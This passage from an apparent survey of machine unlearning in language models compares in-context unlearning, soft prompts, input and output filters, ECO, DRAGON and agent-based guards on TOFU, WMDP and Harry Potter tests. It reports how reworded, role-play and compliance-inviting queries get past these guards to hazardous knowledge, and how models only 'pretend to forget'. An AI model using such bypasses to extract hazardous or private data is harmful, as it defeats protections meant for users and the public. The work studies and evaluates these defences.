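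ICUL worked better in larger models. For ten deletions from the film reviews, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it reduced the tester's success rate by 42% in the smallest Bloom model (560 million weights) and by 54% in the largest (7.1 billion). Accuracy on new reviews also rose with size, from 86.1% in the smallest model to 89% in the one with 3 billion weights. Results were similar for Llama-2-7B, where the tester did little better than guessing for 1, 10 and 20 deletions.

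SQuAD was harder:

| | Accuracy | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 deletions, nothing done | 72.0% | 0.0241 |
| 5 deletions, ICUL | 68.7% | 0.0183 |
| 10 deletions, nothing done | 72.2% | 0.0247 |
| 10 deletions, ICUL | 60.3% | 0.0140 |

Guessing gives 0.01, so the fall from 0.0241 to 0.0183 removed about 40% of the detectable trace, and the fall from 0.0247 to 0.0140 removed about 70%. The second result came with a 12-point drop in accuracy, whereas retraining the model without ten of its 25,000 examples would hardly have changed it. The ten wrong answers in the prompt apparently led the model to answer other questions wrongly too.

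### Which parts of the prompt matter

A prompt with several worked examples might change a model's confidence regardless of how the examples are labelled, so Pawelczyk and colleagues tested three variations. All three used the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model, film reviews and a single deletion.

In one variation, the forgotten review kept its correct label. The tester then recognised the model more often than with ICUL, so the wrong label helps. In another, a random training example with a wrong label replaced the forgotten review. This worked much less well at false positive rates of 1% and below, which supports the idea that the model reacts to seeing the same text again. It also means that an operator can't substitute a harmless sentence for the forgotten text.

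Pawelczyk and colleagues also varied the number of correct examples. With only two, the AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.58 for doing nothing, so the unlearned model was easier to recognise than one left unchanged. Four or six worked best, but an operator cannot know in advance which number will work best for a new dataset. They recommend that anyone who uses ICUL check it with LiRA-Forget. That check might require ten rounds of fine-tuning to produce the shadow models, even if a business chose ICUL to avoid a single round.

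The first variation bears on a dispute about in-context learning. Min and colleagues had found that incorrect labels in a prompt have little effect on accuracy, while Wei and colleagues had found that only larger models follow wrong labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a single wrong label measurably shifts a small model's confidence, even if it rarely changes the answer. If Wei and colleagues are right, however, large models could also follow the wrong labels on queries unrelated to the deletion. In a two-label task with 20 deletions and six correct examples, more than three quarters of the labels in the prompt are wrong.

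### Keeping the data in order to forget it

ICUL requires the operator to keep the data that someone asked it to delete, and to send that data to the model with every query. The ICML paper illustrates the method with a credit record that contains Alice's name, her net worth of 30K, her zip code and a score of "Positive". ICUL changes the score to "Neutral" but leaves the rest of the record unchanged, so the prompt includes Alice's name, net worth and zip code whenever anyone asks about any customer.

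For someone who objects to a company's holding her data, this is worse than an unfulfilled request. The company now needs a readable copy for as long as it uses the model, and if it reaches the model through an API, it sends her record to the provider over and over again. LiRA-Forget cannot detect any of this, because it looks only at the model's confidence. A system could pass the test perfectly with the whole record in its prompt. (Deletion is much simpler if a company has only ever used a record in prompts and never for training, the case that *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) examines.)

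The prompt may also leak. Morris and colleagues reconstructed parts of hidden prompts from the probabilities that a model returned. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite this work and leave open whether ICUL is vulnerable to such attacks. If it is, ICUL could make a record easier to extract, because the prompt contains it word for word, whereas a model that has seen it once among 25,000 records may be unable to recite it.

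Each deletion makes the prompt longer, which slows every query. On Llama-2-7B, a query took 0.40 seconds without ICUL, 0.42 with one deletion, 0.99 with ten and 1.64 with twenty, even though the film reviews in this test are short, often a single sentence. Pawelczyk and colleagues call larger deletion requests infeasible with the current design. If a deleted record takes up 50 tokens, 10,000 deletions would add half a million tokens to every query.

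ICUL's advantage is that it needs less graphics memory, because it only runs the model forwards. On Llama-2-7B it needed 30 to 34 gigabytes, while gradient ascent needed 65 to 69. Pawelczyk and colleagues present the method as a patch until the next retrained version is ready. This makes the storage problem less serious, since the operator would discard the data after days or weeks. But in their experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B again took only about five hours per model on one graphics card. A prompt with twenty deletions adds 1.24 seconds per query, so the added time would reach five hours after about 14,000 queries. A busy service would do better to collect the day's deletion requests and repeat the fine-tuning overnight, which also removes the records completely from that stage of training. ICUL makes more sense for a service with few queries, or one whose fine-tuning takes much longer.

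Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the limit on length. They replaced the written examples with 10 to 50 "soft" tokens, which are lists of numbers that a program adjusts by training while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training minimises

$$L = L_f + \alpha L_r + \beta L_{KL}$$

The first term pushes the model towards a neutral answer such as "unknown" for examples in the forget set. The second rewards correct answers on the retain set, and the third keeps the model's probabilities on that set close to their original values. The prompt stays the same length regardless of how many examples are deleted. The forget sets contained between 900 and 5,081 examples, and Llama-2-7B's accuracy on them dropped substantially, with little change on the retain set.

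Soft tokens contain no readable copy of the data, and the operator needs the forget set only while training them. But that training requires gradients from the model, so a business with ordinary API access can't use the method. Bhaila and colleagues made the model refuse to judge a kind of review rather than removing the influence of particular reviews. Accuracy dropped just as much on reviews that resembled the forget set but had never been in the training data, while a retrained model would still judge most of them correctly.

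### Later tests on other tasks

In the original experiments, the model had to give a label or a short answer about data from fine-tuning. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to use ICUL, or even evaluate it, when the model writes freely. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) criticises the method for mainly testing the ability to classify text rather than actual knowledge. A model that becomes less sure whether a review is negative may still be able to quote it.

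Gallipoli and Cagliero (2025), in *In-Context Unlearning for Text Summarization using Large Language Models*, applied the idea to longer answers. They asked three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to summarise every aspect of a document except one, such as every aspect of a news article except health. Every prompt included an instruction to leave out that aspect, and four of the five prompt designs also included up to five worked examples. Some examples omitted the forbidden summary, and others replaced it with a refusal. None used a false answer as ICUL uses a wrong label, so the experiment tests a related method, not ICUL itself.

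The instruction often failed. The test set had 99 articles that dealt with health, and the number of health summaries that still appeared was:

| Model | Instruction only | Best design with examples | Gradient ascent | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 52 | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 44 | 39 | 14 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 28 | 40 | 7 | 6 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) fine-tunes a model to prefer one answer over another. Except on Llama, it removed far more health summaries than any prompt did. It produced much better summaries of the permitted aspects, partly because fine-tuning had taught the models the format of the reference summaries. Adding examples to the prompt made the forbidden aspect more common in Phi-4-mini's output.

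Gallipoli and Cagliero still recommend prompts when computing power is scarce. Including training, DPO took nearly ten times as long as the prompts. But once trained, the DPO model wrote summaries three times as fast as a model that had to process five examples first. At those ratios, DPO would take less total time than the prompts if the workload were more than about 15 times as large as in the test.

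ICUL looks stronger in a 2026 comparison that used much larger models. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, tested it on knowledge that the models had acquired in their original training, with no fine-tuning beforehand. These are the scores before and after ICUL on the hazardous-knowledge questions of WMDP, where lower is better, and on the general exam MMLU:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security | MMLU |
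|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 44.9 | 44.3 → 33.1 | 45.8 → 15.9 | 54.1 → 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.6 → 46.0 | 57.8 → 39.2 | 60.5 → 24.8 | 79.5 → 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.8 → 38.6 | 74.0 → 49.2 | 66.5 → 24.6 | 84.7 → 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6 → 33.2 | 69.9 → 31.5 | 67.5 → 23.3 | 84.5 → 79.9 |

A plain instruction did much less, lowering GPT-4.1's biology score only to 85.0. The two larger models also lost less general ability than the smaller ones. This fits the earlier finding that ICUL improves with model size, and it eases the worry that large models would follow the wrong labels everywhere. On Zephyr-7B, where fine-tuning was an option, NPO gave a slightly lower biology score (43.1) and a slightly higher MMLU score (48.6) than ICUL, and the soft prompts of Bhaila and colleagues did better still on both (32.1 and 50.6).

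These scores don't show that the models behave as if they had never learned the material, because nobody can retrain GPT-4.1 without it for comparison. Zephyr's 15.9% on computer security may even be evidence that it doesn't behave that way, since guessing would give 25%. A prompt full of wrong answers could well teach a model to avoid the correct answers it would otherwise choose.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the methods with reworded questions, role play, questions asked in reverse and phrases that invite the model to comply. ICUL became less effective, which they attributed to its reliance on the examples in the forget set. They had an interest in this result because their paper promotes a rival method, in which a small model writes a new prompt for each query. But we would expect the same result if ICUL depends on the model matching the question to text in its prompt, since a reworded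 question matches less closely and the original knowledge is still in the weights.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, similarly object that unlearning prompts often suit one situation and may not carry over to others. They prefer to change the weights, and they tested six methods that do so on TOFU by putting the forgotten fact in the prompt and then asking about it, as a user might with her own records. On the small model Gemma-2B-IT, performance was between 15.5% and 100% worse than before unlearning, and some methods left the model writing nonsense even though the prompt contained the answer. ICUL causes no such lasting damage, because removing its prompt restores the original model. While that prompt is in place, though, a user who supplies the true answer gives the model two contradictory versions of the same record, and none of these studies tested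 which one it follows.

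## Unlearning with instructions, filters and altered inputs

ICUL puts the records that the model should forget into the prompt. A guardrail needs only a description of what to withhold, such as a topic or a list of names. An operator can place one at three points around an unchanged model:

- An instruction goes in front of every query and tells the model to answer as if it did not know the topic.
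- An input filter checks the query before the model receives it. If the query concerns the forgotten material, a program blocks or alters it.
- An output filter checks the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if it contains forgotten material.

An instruction works only if the model recognises the topic and follows the instruction. A filter uses a separate program to recognise the topic, and this can be anything from a list of names to another language model.

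Input and output filters miss different disclosures. Suppose an operator filters for the name of the woman who wanted her address removed. If someone asks where she lives, the answer may be just a street and a number, so an output filter will miss it. If someone asks who lives at that address, her name appears only in the answer, so an input filter will miss it.

Thaker and colleagues tested guardrails on Who's Harry Potter, TOFU and WMDP. They kept the wording simple and did not adapt it to each model, because they wanted a baseline that more elaborate methods should have to beat. They argue for guardrails on the assumption that users have only API access.

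### One instruction about Harry Potter

In the Harry Potter test, GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. Thaker and colleagues told each model to answer as if it had never known the series and not to mention that it had unlearned anything.

The instruction roughly halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, though 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered it further. With the same instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the 7B model did after those 20 steps. GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama model, fine-tuned or not. Larger models seem to follow the instruction better, but this doesn't show that instructions work better than fine-tuning, since nobody fine-tuned the larger models.

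Llama-2-7B sometimes failed by revealing knowledge it denied having. Asked for the potion that makes the drinker look like someone else, it claimed never to have heard of it and then named Polyjuice Potion. Asked what Snape taught, it denied any knowledge of brewing but mentioned Harry Potter and Hogwarts unprompted. GPT-4 usually said it had no information, but when a question described an owl bringing a boy an invitation to a school, it completed the sentence with "magic and wizardry" before apologising that it couldn't give further details.

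The instruction also affected questions that had nothing to do with Harry Potter. These are accuracy scores for Llama-2-7B:

| Test | Original | 120 steps of fine-tuning | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (school science) | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.639 |
| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.455 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.336 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible ending) | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.189 |

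HellaSwag offers four endings to each passage, so guessing would score 0.25, and the model scored lower. Thaker and colleagues suggest that such models are very sensitive to how a question is phrased. An operator who adds an instruction to every query accepts this risk for every user, including the great majority who never ask about the forgotten topic. The researchers ran these four tests only on Llama-2-7B, so larger models may be less affected.

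### Output filters on TOFU

On TOFU, the instruction did not change the model's answers. The model had mostly memorised the answers word for word during fine-tuning, which may be why a general request had no effect.

Thaker and colleagues therefore let the model answer and tried four output filters. For two of them, they gave GPT-4 or an ordinary Llama-2-7B the list of forgotten authors and asked whether the text contained information about any of those authors. For the third, they added one layer to Llama-2-7B and trained only that layer to classify TOFU's texts. The fourth searched for the authors' names.

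In each cell below, the first figure is the share of forget-set questions the system refused to answer, and the second is the share of retain-set questions it answered correctly.

| Share of authors to forget | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B with a trained layer | Name search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.0% / 99.8% | 82.5% / 75.3% | 97% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| 5% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 99% / 99% | 94% / 100% |
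| 10% | 92.2% / 99.5% | 92.5% / 21.2% | 97% / 93% | 92% / 100% |

The filters caught more than 90% of forget-set questions in 11 of the 12 settings, but the ordinary Llama model did so on the two larger forget sets by rejecting nearly everything. GPT-4 did much better, perhaps because it had written the TOFU data. But it would be unsuitable for a hospital, which could not send its patients' details to another company for checking. The trained layer avoids this problem and needs only one graphics card, though the operator has to train a new layer for each forget set.

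Thaker and colleagues conclude that the name search easily beat the other filters. It was the only one that never made the model lose a correct answer on the retain set, though the trained layer caught more questions on the two larger forget sets. The search works because nearly every TOFU question contains the name of exactly one author. Real people share names, and can be mentioned without them, as "my neighbour" or "the new head teacher". Because a name search can nearly solve TOFU, the benchmark is a poor test of whether a method can separate one person's information from another's. The researchers ask for test data with more connections between records.

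The name search also breaks the truth ratio, one of TOFU's measures. The ratio's denominator is the probability of the correct paraphrases. Most of them contain the author's name, so the filter reduces their probability to zero and leaves the ratio undefined.

Even small error rates on the retain set matter, because requests about people the model should forget are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries a day and ten of them concern someone on the list. With GPT-4's rates from the bottom row, the filter would stop about nine of the ten. If all the errors on the retain set were wrongful refusals, it would also refuse about 500 harmless queries.

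### Hazardous questions and a comparison with dampening

The answer to a WMDP question is a single letter, which gives an output filter nothing to judge. Thaker and colleagues therefore compared an instruction with an input filter. The instruction told the model to answer incorrectly if the query could help someone create a weapon. The filter had three steps:

1. Ask Llama-2-7B whether the question concerns subjects such as biology or computer science. If not, pass it on unchanged.
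2. If it does, ask whether the question would suit a general college exam in those subjects. If so, pass it on unchanged.
3. If not, put an instruction to give a random wrong answer in front of it.

The first step is there because the second on its own would reject a history question for not belonging in a biology exam.

The table compares these guardrails with RMU and selective synaptic dampening. Selective synaptic dampening is the closest method here to pruning, and it shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for other data. Lower scores are better in the first three columns and higher scores in the rest. MT-Bench measures the model's conversation quality.

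| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security | Virology (MMLU) | All of MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 45.8 | 44.0 | 52.4 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 35.3 | 37.4 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 6.48 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 50.2 | 33.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 45.8 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

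Dampening lowered the biology score by 13.5 points and the general MMLU score by 17.4, so it harmed general knowledge more than the knowledge it was meant to remove. The input filter, which requires no training, lowered biology by 16.2 points and MMLU by only 1.5, so on these figures it is far more selective than dampening. However, Thaker and colleagues copied the dampening and RMU results from the paper that introduced WMDP and did not test selective pruning, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well deleting neurons would have worked.

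RMU was much better than either guardrail at removing knowledge of biology and computer security. But it had no effect on chemistry, and it cut the score in virology, an ordinary college subject, almost to guessing. The filter left most of virology intact, though the model's biology score of 47.5 still reflects a lot of hazardous knowledge. Thaker and colleagues call the plain instruction a quick check on other results rather than a realistic competitor.

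They also trained a filter on WMDP's collection of scientific articles, but it sorted the exam questions no better than chance, perhaps because the articles look so different from multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the exam questions and tested it on the other half, where it lowered the biology score to 31.7 and left virology at 49.4. An operator could similarly train a filter on real user queries, but the first attempt shows that a filter trained on a subject in one format can fail to recognise it in another.

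Instructions are just as unpredictable. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) told Zephyr-7B not to answer questions in the hazardous subjects correctly, but its biology score fell only from 64.2 to 63.2. (Zephyr-7B is apparently also the model in the table above, since the dampening scores are identical.) The same instruction lowered the larger Yi-34B's biology score from 76.2 to 43.0, but also lowered its MMLU score from 72.8 to 61.0. So the effect depends on both the wording and the model, and a model that follows the instruction may also apply it where it shouldn't.

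### Soft prompts and corrupted queries

The soft prompts of Bhaila and colleagues, described in the last section, replace the written instruction with a learned one, but they still accompany every query, harmless or not. ECO, Liu and colleagues' method, changes only the queries that a classifier flags. It corrupts their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the network.

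1. Train a small language model to judge whether a query concerns the forgotten material. For TOFU, the researchers trained it on the whole forget set. For WMDP, they used artificial questions so that the classifier would not see the real ones.
2. Choose a threshold for flagging a query, using a separate set of labelled examples.
3. If the classifier's probability for a new query is below the threshold, pass the query on unchanged.
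4. Otherwise, add noise to the first number in each token's embedding and let the model answer the corrupted query.

Conformal prediction can set the threshold from an error rate α that the operator accepts. For each of n labelled examples, the program subtracts the classifier's probability for the correct label from 1. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.8, the program flags every query to which the classifier assigns at least a 20% probability of concerning the forgotten material. The error rate holds on average for queries that resemble the labelled examples, but not necessarily for unusual ones.

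The strength of the noise, σ, is a single number. A retrained model is not available, so the operator sets a target for how it would probably behave, such as 25% accuracy on four-option questions. The program then measures the distance d between the model's actual score and the target at two nearby strengths, and adjusts σ accordingly:

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu)-d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

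Suppose σ is 10 and the program tries 9 and 11 (so μ is 1). If accuracy is 20 points from the target at 9 and 12 points away at 11, the slope is −4. With a step size η of 0.5, the next value of σ is 12. The program only has to run the model, not calculate gradients inside it. Liu and colleagues tuned σ for WMDP once, on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4, and reused the value for all other models.

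On Zephyr-7B, ECO lowered the biology score from 64.2 to 24.7, chemistry from 48.3 to 26.5 and computer security from 43.1 to 24.4, while the MMLU score stayed at 58.9. Results were similar for much larger models, up to one with 236 billion weights. A model that receives a garbled question can only guess, so scores near 25 are expected. It is more impressive that the classifier separated the hazardous questions from the harmless ones so well.

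ECO also worked when the subject to be removed was closely related to one that had to be kept. When Liu and colleagues used it to remove law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell to 24.5% on law questions but stayed at 74.1% on jurisprudence questions. RMU lowered accuracy on jurisprudence to 37.0%. ECO has the easier task because its classifier only has to tell two sets of exam questions apart, while RMU has to separate two subjects that the network may store together.

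Liu and colleagues argue against refusing every flagged query, which a classifier this good would make possible, because a retrained model would hardly ever give a standard refusal. On TOFU, a version of ECO that sets some of the embedding's numbers to zero produced a distribution of truth ratios almost identical to the retrained model's, with no loss on the retain set. For models trained on the first Harry Potter book, they measured how closely the generated text resembled the book. ECO reduced the average gap between these models and a model without that training from 74.7 to 2.1.

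ECO stores only the classifier and σ, with no readable copy of the forgotten data. But for TOFU, the classifier was itself trained on the data someone asked to delete. The operator also needs access to the embeddings, which the model's provider has but a business with ordinary API access does not.

### Guards that write instructions or edit answers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAGON*, returned to instructions in plain language, but had a second model write a new one for each flagged query. This works through an API, because the main model receives only text. For personal data, the steps are:

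1. When a deletion request arrives, a language model on the operator's own computers writes four paraphrases of each question that the system should no longer answer. The operator stores the embedding of the closest one, and not the original question or its answer.
2. For each new query, a program adds up three signals and compares the total with a threshold.
3. If the query exceeds the threshold, the program makes up false details about the person. A guard model, Llama-3.1-8B with fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, writes step-by-step instructions for avoiding a leak.
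4. The main model answers on the basis of the false details and the instructions.

The total in the second step is

$$f(x) = \text{EM}(x) + \max_{u}\,\text{sim}(e_u, e) + I\big(p(x) > \tau_1\big)$$

EM is 1 if the query contains the name of a forgotten person and 0 otherwise. The middle term is the query's similarity to the closest stored paraphrase. The last term is 1 if a trained classifier gives the query a probability above τ₁. A query that names a forgotten person, has a similarity of 0.9 and triggers the classifier scores 2.9. The operator must still keep a list of the people who wanted to be forgotten in order to check for their names.

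On Zephyr-7B, DRAGON lowered the score on hazardous biology questions from 64.3 to 25.3, and the MMLU score only from 59.0 to 58.9. GPT-4o, rather than the guard model, wrote the instructions for the hazardous questions, which Wang and colleagues consider acceptable because the queries contain no private data.

For TOFU, they used a deviation score that combines word overlap on the forget set and the retain set, and they treat lower values as better:

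| Llama-2-7B | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 41.1 | 39.5 | 39.7 |
| A simpler filter with an instruction | 43.5 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| DRAGON without step-by-step instructions | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| DRAGON | 21.4 | 23.1 | 26.5 |

DRAGON has the lowest scores, but the simpler filter comes much closer to the retrained model. If the aim is for the model to behave as though it had never seen the data, DRAGON's step-by-step instructions make the result worse.

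The false details raise another problem. In one example, an invented author's father is a florist and his mother a game developer in the original model's answer, but they are a respected writer and a police officer in DRAGON's. This is harmless when the author doesn't exist, but a real person who had asked a company to stop giving out her details might be unhappy if it gave out false ones instead.

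Sanyal and Mandal (2025), in *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, act on the answer instead of the query. Their system, ALU, uses four agents, which are language models with separate roles:

1. The first answers the query normally.
2. The second looks for direct or indirect references to anyone on a list of names, and writes five versions of the answer without them.
3. The third, GPT-4o, rates each version from 1 to 5 for how well it removes the references and how useful it remains.
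4. The fourth combines the best versions, or refuses to answer if their average rating is too low.

ALU requires no training and stores only the list of names. When it was used to make Llama-2-7B forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, the model's word overlap with the correct answers was 0.054 on the forget set and 0.772 on the retain set. *GUARD* (2025), which detects and restricts forgotten material while the model is writing, reports an overlap of 0.98 for the unchanged model on the retain set. If the two measurements are comparable, ALU also changes many answers that it should leave alone. *GUARD*'s own method kept 0.98 on the retain set and scored 0.391 on the forget set, close to the 0.408 of a retrained model.

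ALU scored 26.3 in biology, 25.1 in chemistry and 24.8 in computer security on WMDP, and 57.6 on MMLU. After Sanyal and Mandal added the name of a chemical compound to the list, the system also stopped answering questions only indirectly related to that compound. They call this desirable, but a developer who wants the system to keep answering other chemistry questions would probably disagree.

Running four agents also takes time. In a test with Qwen-2.5-14B, ALU took about 36 seconds however many names were on the list. ICUL took 9 seconds for 20 names, 32 for 100 and 61 for 200, so ALU was faster only for long lists. *AegisLLM* describes another four-agent system (an orchestrator, a deflector, a responder and an evaluator) with automatically optimized prompts, and reports near-perfect unlearning on WMDP.

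### When the guard doesn't recognise the query

A filter fails differently from an edit to the weights. If it misses a query, the unchanged model answers with everything it knows. For a filter that catches a share c of hazardous questions and reduces the model to guessing on those, overall accuracy is

$$c\,g + (1-c)\,a$$

where g is the accuracy of guessing and a is the accuracy of the unprotected model. With g = 25% and a = 64%, a filter that catches 95% of the questions gives an accuracy of about 27%. That looks like nearly complete forgetting, but someone who asks one of the missed questions has no protection at all.

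Wang and colleagues compared how many forget-set queries three detectors recognise:

| Detector | TOFU 1% | TOFU 5% | TOFU 10% | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, as in ECO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.2% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| DRAGON | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

All three detectors do well on TOFU, where the names in the questions show which ones to flag. On WMDP, the small classifier misses about a fifth of the questions in chemistry and computer security. This is hard to reconcile with ECO's own results. If its classifier had missed 15.8% of the biology questions, the formula would give an accuracy of about 31%, not 24.7%. The two groups probably trained their classifiers differently, which suggests that a classifier's quality depends a lot on who builds it.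 The comparison also omits how many harmless queries each detector flags, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% in every column.

These tests use ordinary questions. Guardrails work less well on hostile or merely unusual queries because these look less like the examples used to build the filter. *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-round Thinking* reports that, in the worst case, such queries raised the accuracy of models behind input filters from about 25% to 67.0% on questions about hazardous knowledge. Unprotected models in the ECO experiments scored between 64% and 77% in biology, so a filter that fails this badly offers little protection. Liu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on altered versions of the queries recognises more of these variations, but nobody can list them all in advance.

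Checking the answer as well as the query gives the operator a second chance to catch a leak, but it doesn't help if the information gets out before the answer. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that models now often work as agents that reason in several steps and call other programs, and that both their reasoning and the text they send to those programs may be visible. TOFU and similar benchmarks check only the answer. ALU has a related weakness, since its first agent writes out the forgotten information in full before the others remove it.

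*REDaCT* (2026) extends the filter to the reasoning that some models write before they answer. A detector labels each sentence of the reasoning to find the first that leaks forgotten information. The program keeps everything before that sentence, replaces the rest with a learned embedding that steers the model away from the leak, and has the model continue from there. The program then checks the answer too. The user gets a coherent response instead of a refusal, but the detector has to recognise forgotten material wherever it appears in the reasoning or the answer.

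## What stays in the network after pruning and after prompting

A developer might want a model to forget that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages in which a model recalls such a fact. First, some feed-forward layers look up the subject and add stored information about it to the list of numbers at the subject's position in the text. Then, at the end of the question, later parts of the network extract the relevant detail and turn it into a word, here "Paris". Pruning and prompting can both keep that word out of the answer, but they act on the network differently.

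### The same question in three networks

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron, a form that Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) use in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* With h_i(z) for the activation of neuron i and w_i for its output weights, the layer computes

$$f(z) = b_{out} + \sum_i h_i(z)\,w_i$$

Pruning neuron p removes its term:

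$$f_{\text{pruned}}(z) = b_{out} + \sum_{i \neq p} h_i(z)\,w_i$$

The term is gone for every input, however someone phrases the question.

A prompt leaves every w_i as it was and changes z instead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the list of numbers at position t after layer l as

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where a comes from the attention layer and m from the feed-forward layer. Text in front of the question gives each attention head more positions to average over and leaves a smaller share for the question itself. This changes a, so different numbers arrive at the later feed-forward layers and their neurons have different activations. In a new conversation without the prompt, the same question produces the original activations again.

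An instruction placed after the question cannot affect what the model computes at the word "Tower", because information only passes from earlier positions to later ones. An instruction placed before the question can affect the lookup, but is not guaranteed to.

Here is an invented example with three neurons in one layer. The second column shows how much each neuron adds to the score for "Paris" per unit of activation, and the other columns show the activations.

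| Neuron | Effect on "Paris" | Unchanged network | Pruned network | Prompted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, active on the Eiffel Tower | +1.5 | 2 | deleted | 2 |
| B, active on anything French | +0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C, active on requests for secrecy | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total score for "Paris" | | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods lower the score from 4 to 1, so a tester who only reads the answers can't tell them apart. Without the instruction, the prompted network's score returns to 4, while the pruned network's score stays at 1. But neuron B still slightly raises the pruned network's score for "Paris", and a question that activates B more strongly would raise the score again.

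A prompt could also work by lowering A's activation. ECO, which corrupts the query's embeddings, probably does something like this, since the model never receives a recognisable question about the tower. Either way, the weights that store the fact are intact.

### Models that "pretend to forget"

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro and colleagues looked for the layer in which a request to forget takes effect. They first fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models to reply "forgot" if the answer to a question is a word the operator has put between two special markers in the prompt, and to answer normally if it isn't. On TOFU's questions about real authors, Llama-2-7B replied "forgot" in 85% of the cases where it should have, and gave the correct answer in 80% of the others.

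Takashiro and colleagues then marked the word "Paris", asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, and read each layer with the logit lens. "Paris" appeared inside the network shortly before the end of the prompt. "Forgot" replaced it only at the prompt's last token, and only in the last layer. The average over a set of questions about world facts showed a similar pattern. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget", because the models still compute the answer and replace it only in the last layer.

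The model must have recalled "Paris" rather than copied it from between the markers in the prompt, because "Paris" still appeared inside the network when the researchers marked "Japan" instead.

The paper's numerical evidence is weaker than this example. Its internal answer score counts the layers in which the lens ranks the correct answer first. The best-balanced version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.03 on questions about the authors and 0.14 on questions about world facts. By the paper's definition, both scores mean less than one layer per question. If the researchers divided by the number of layers without mentioning it, 0.14 would still be only four or five of the 32 layers.

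However, a low score doesn't show that the answer is missing. Some of the models were fine-tuned only in the last layer, which cannot make the earlier layers forget anything, yet they scored between 0.00 and 0.05. The paper attributes this to "an aggressive forgetting mechanism", but it is more likely that the lens often fails to detect an answer that the earlier layers contain.

The result applies to ordinary prompting only by analogy, because the models had learned to obey the marker through changes to their weights. When Takashiro and colleagues gave the original models a plain instruction to forget, none of them ever replied "forgot" in the TOFU tests. A model given a plain instruction, or ICUL's wrong examples, may respond in a different layer or not look up the fact at all. The fact stays in the model's weights because prompting doesn't change them, but it is an open question whether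 the model still recalls the fact while the prompt is there. Llama-2-7B apparently did when it denied knowing a potion and then named it.

### Why a pruned network may still know the answer

Pruning removes something from the weights, but a model may store one fact in several places. Chang and colleagues studied passages that language models had memorised almost word for word. In GPT2-XL, they compared deleting 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers with deleting the same total number from a single layer. Spreading the deletions over many layers erased much more of the passage. The only exception was the first layer, where the deletions also badly damaged other passages. A developer who finds one important group of neurons has therefore probably missed others.

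A fact may also be retrievable in more than one way. When Wu and colleagues deleted neurons to hide phone numbers, exposure fell much less for wordings that were absent from the training text than for wordings that appeared in it.

Pruning is also difficult because one neuron can serve several facts. When Chang and colleagues deleted the neurons identified for one postal address, the model also got worse at other addresses. They saw similar overlaps between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. They could not tell whether their method had picked the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

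If models do share neurons in this way, selective pruning will tend to leave part of the unwanted knowledge in place. A neuron that is active on both the forget set and the retain set gets a low score, so it stays in the network, along with whatever it contributes to the unwanted fact. In the example, neuron B would stay because the developer still wants the model to know about France. Pruning B too would remove more of the fact but damage everything else the neuron does.

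Finally, other components can take over from a deleted one. McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts. While the model processed a prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made layer 20 contribute much more than usual to the model's original answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

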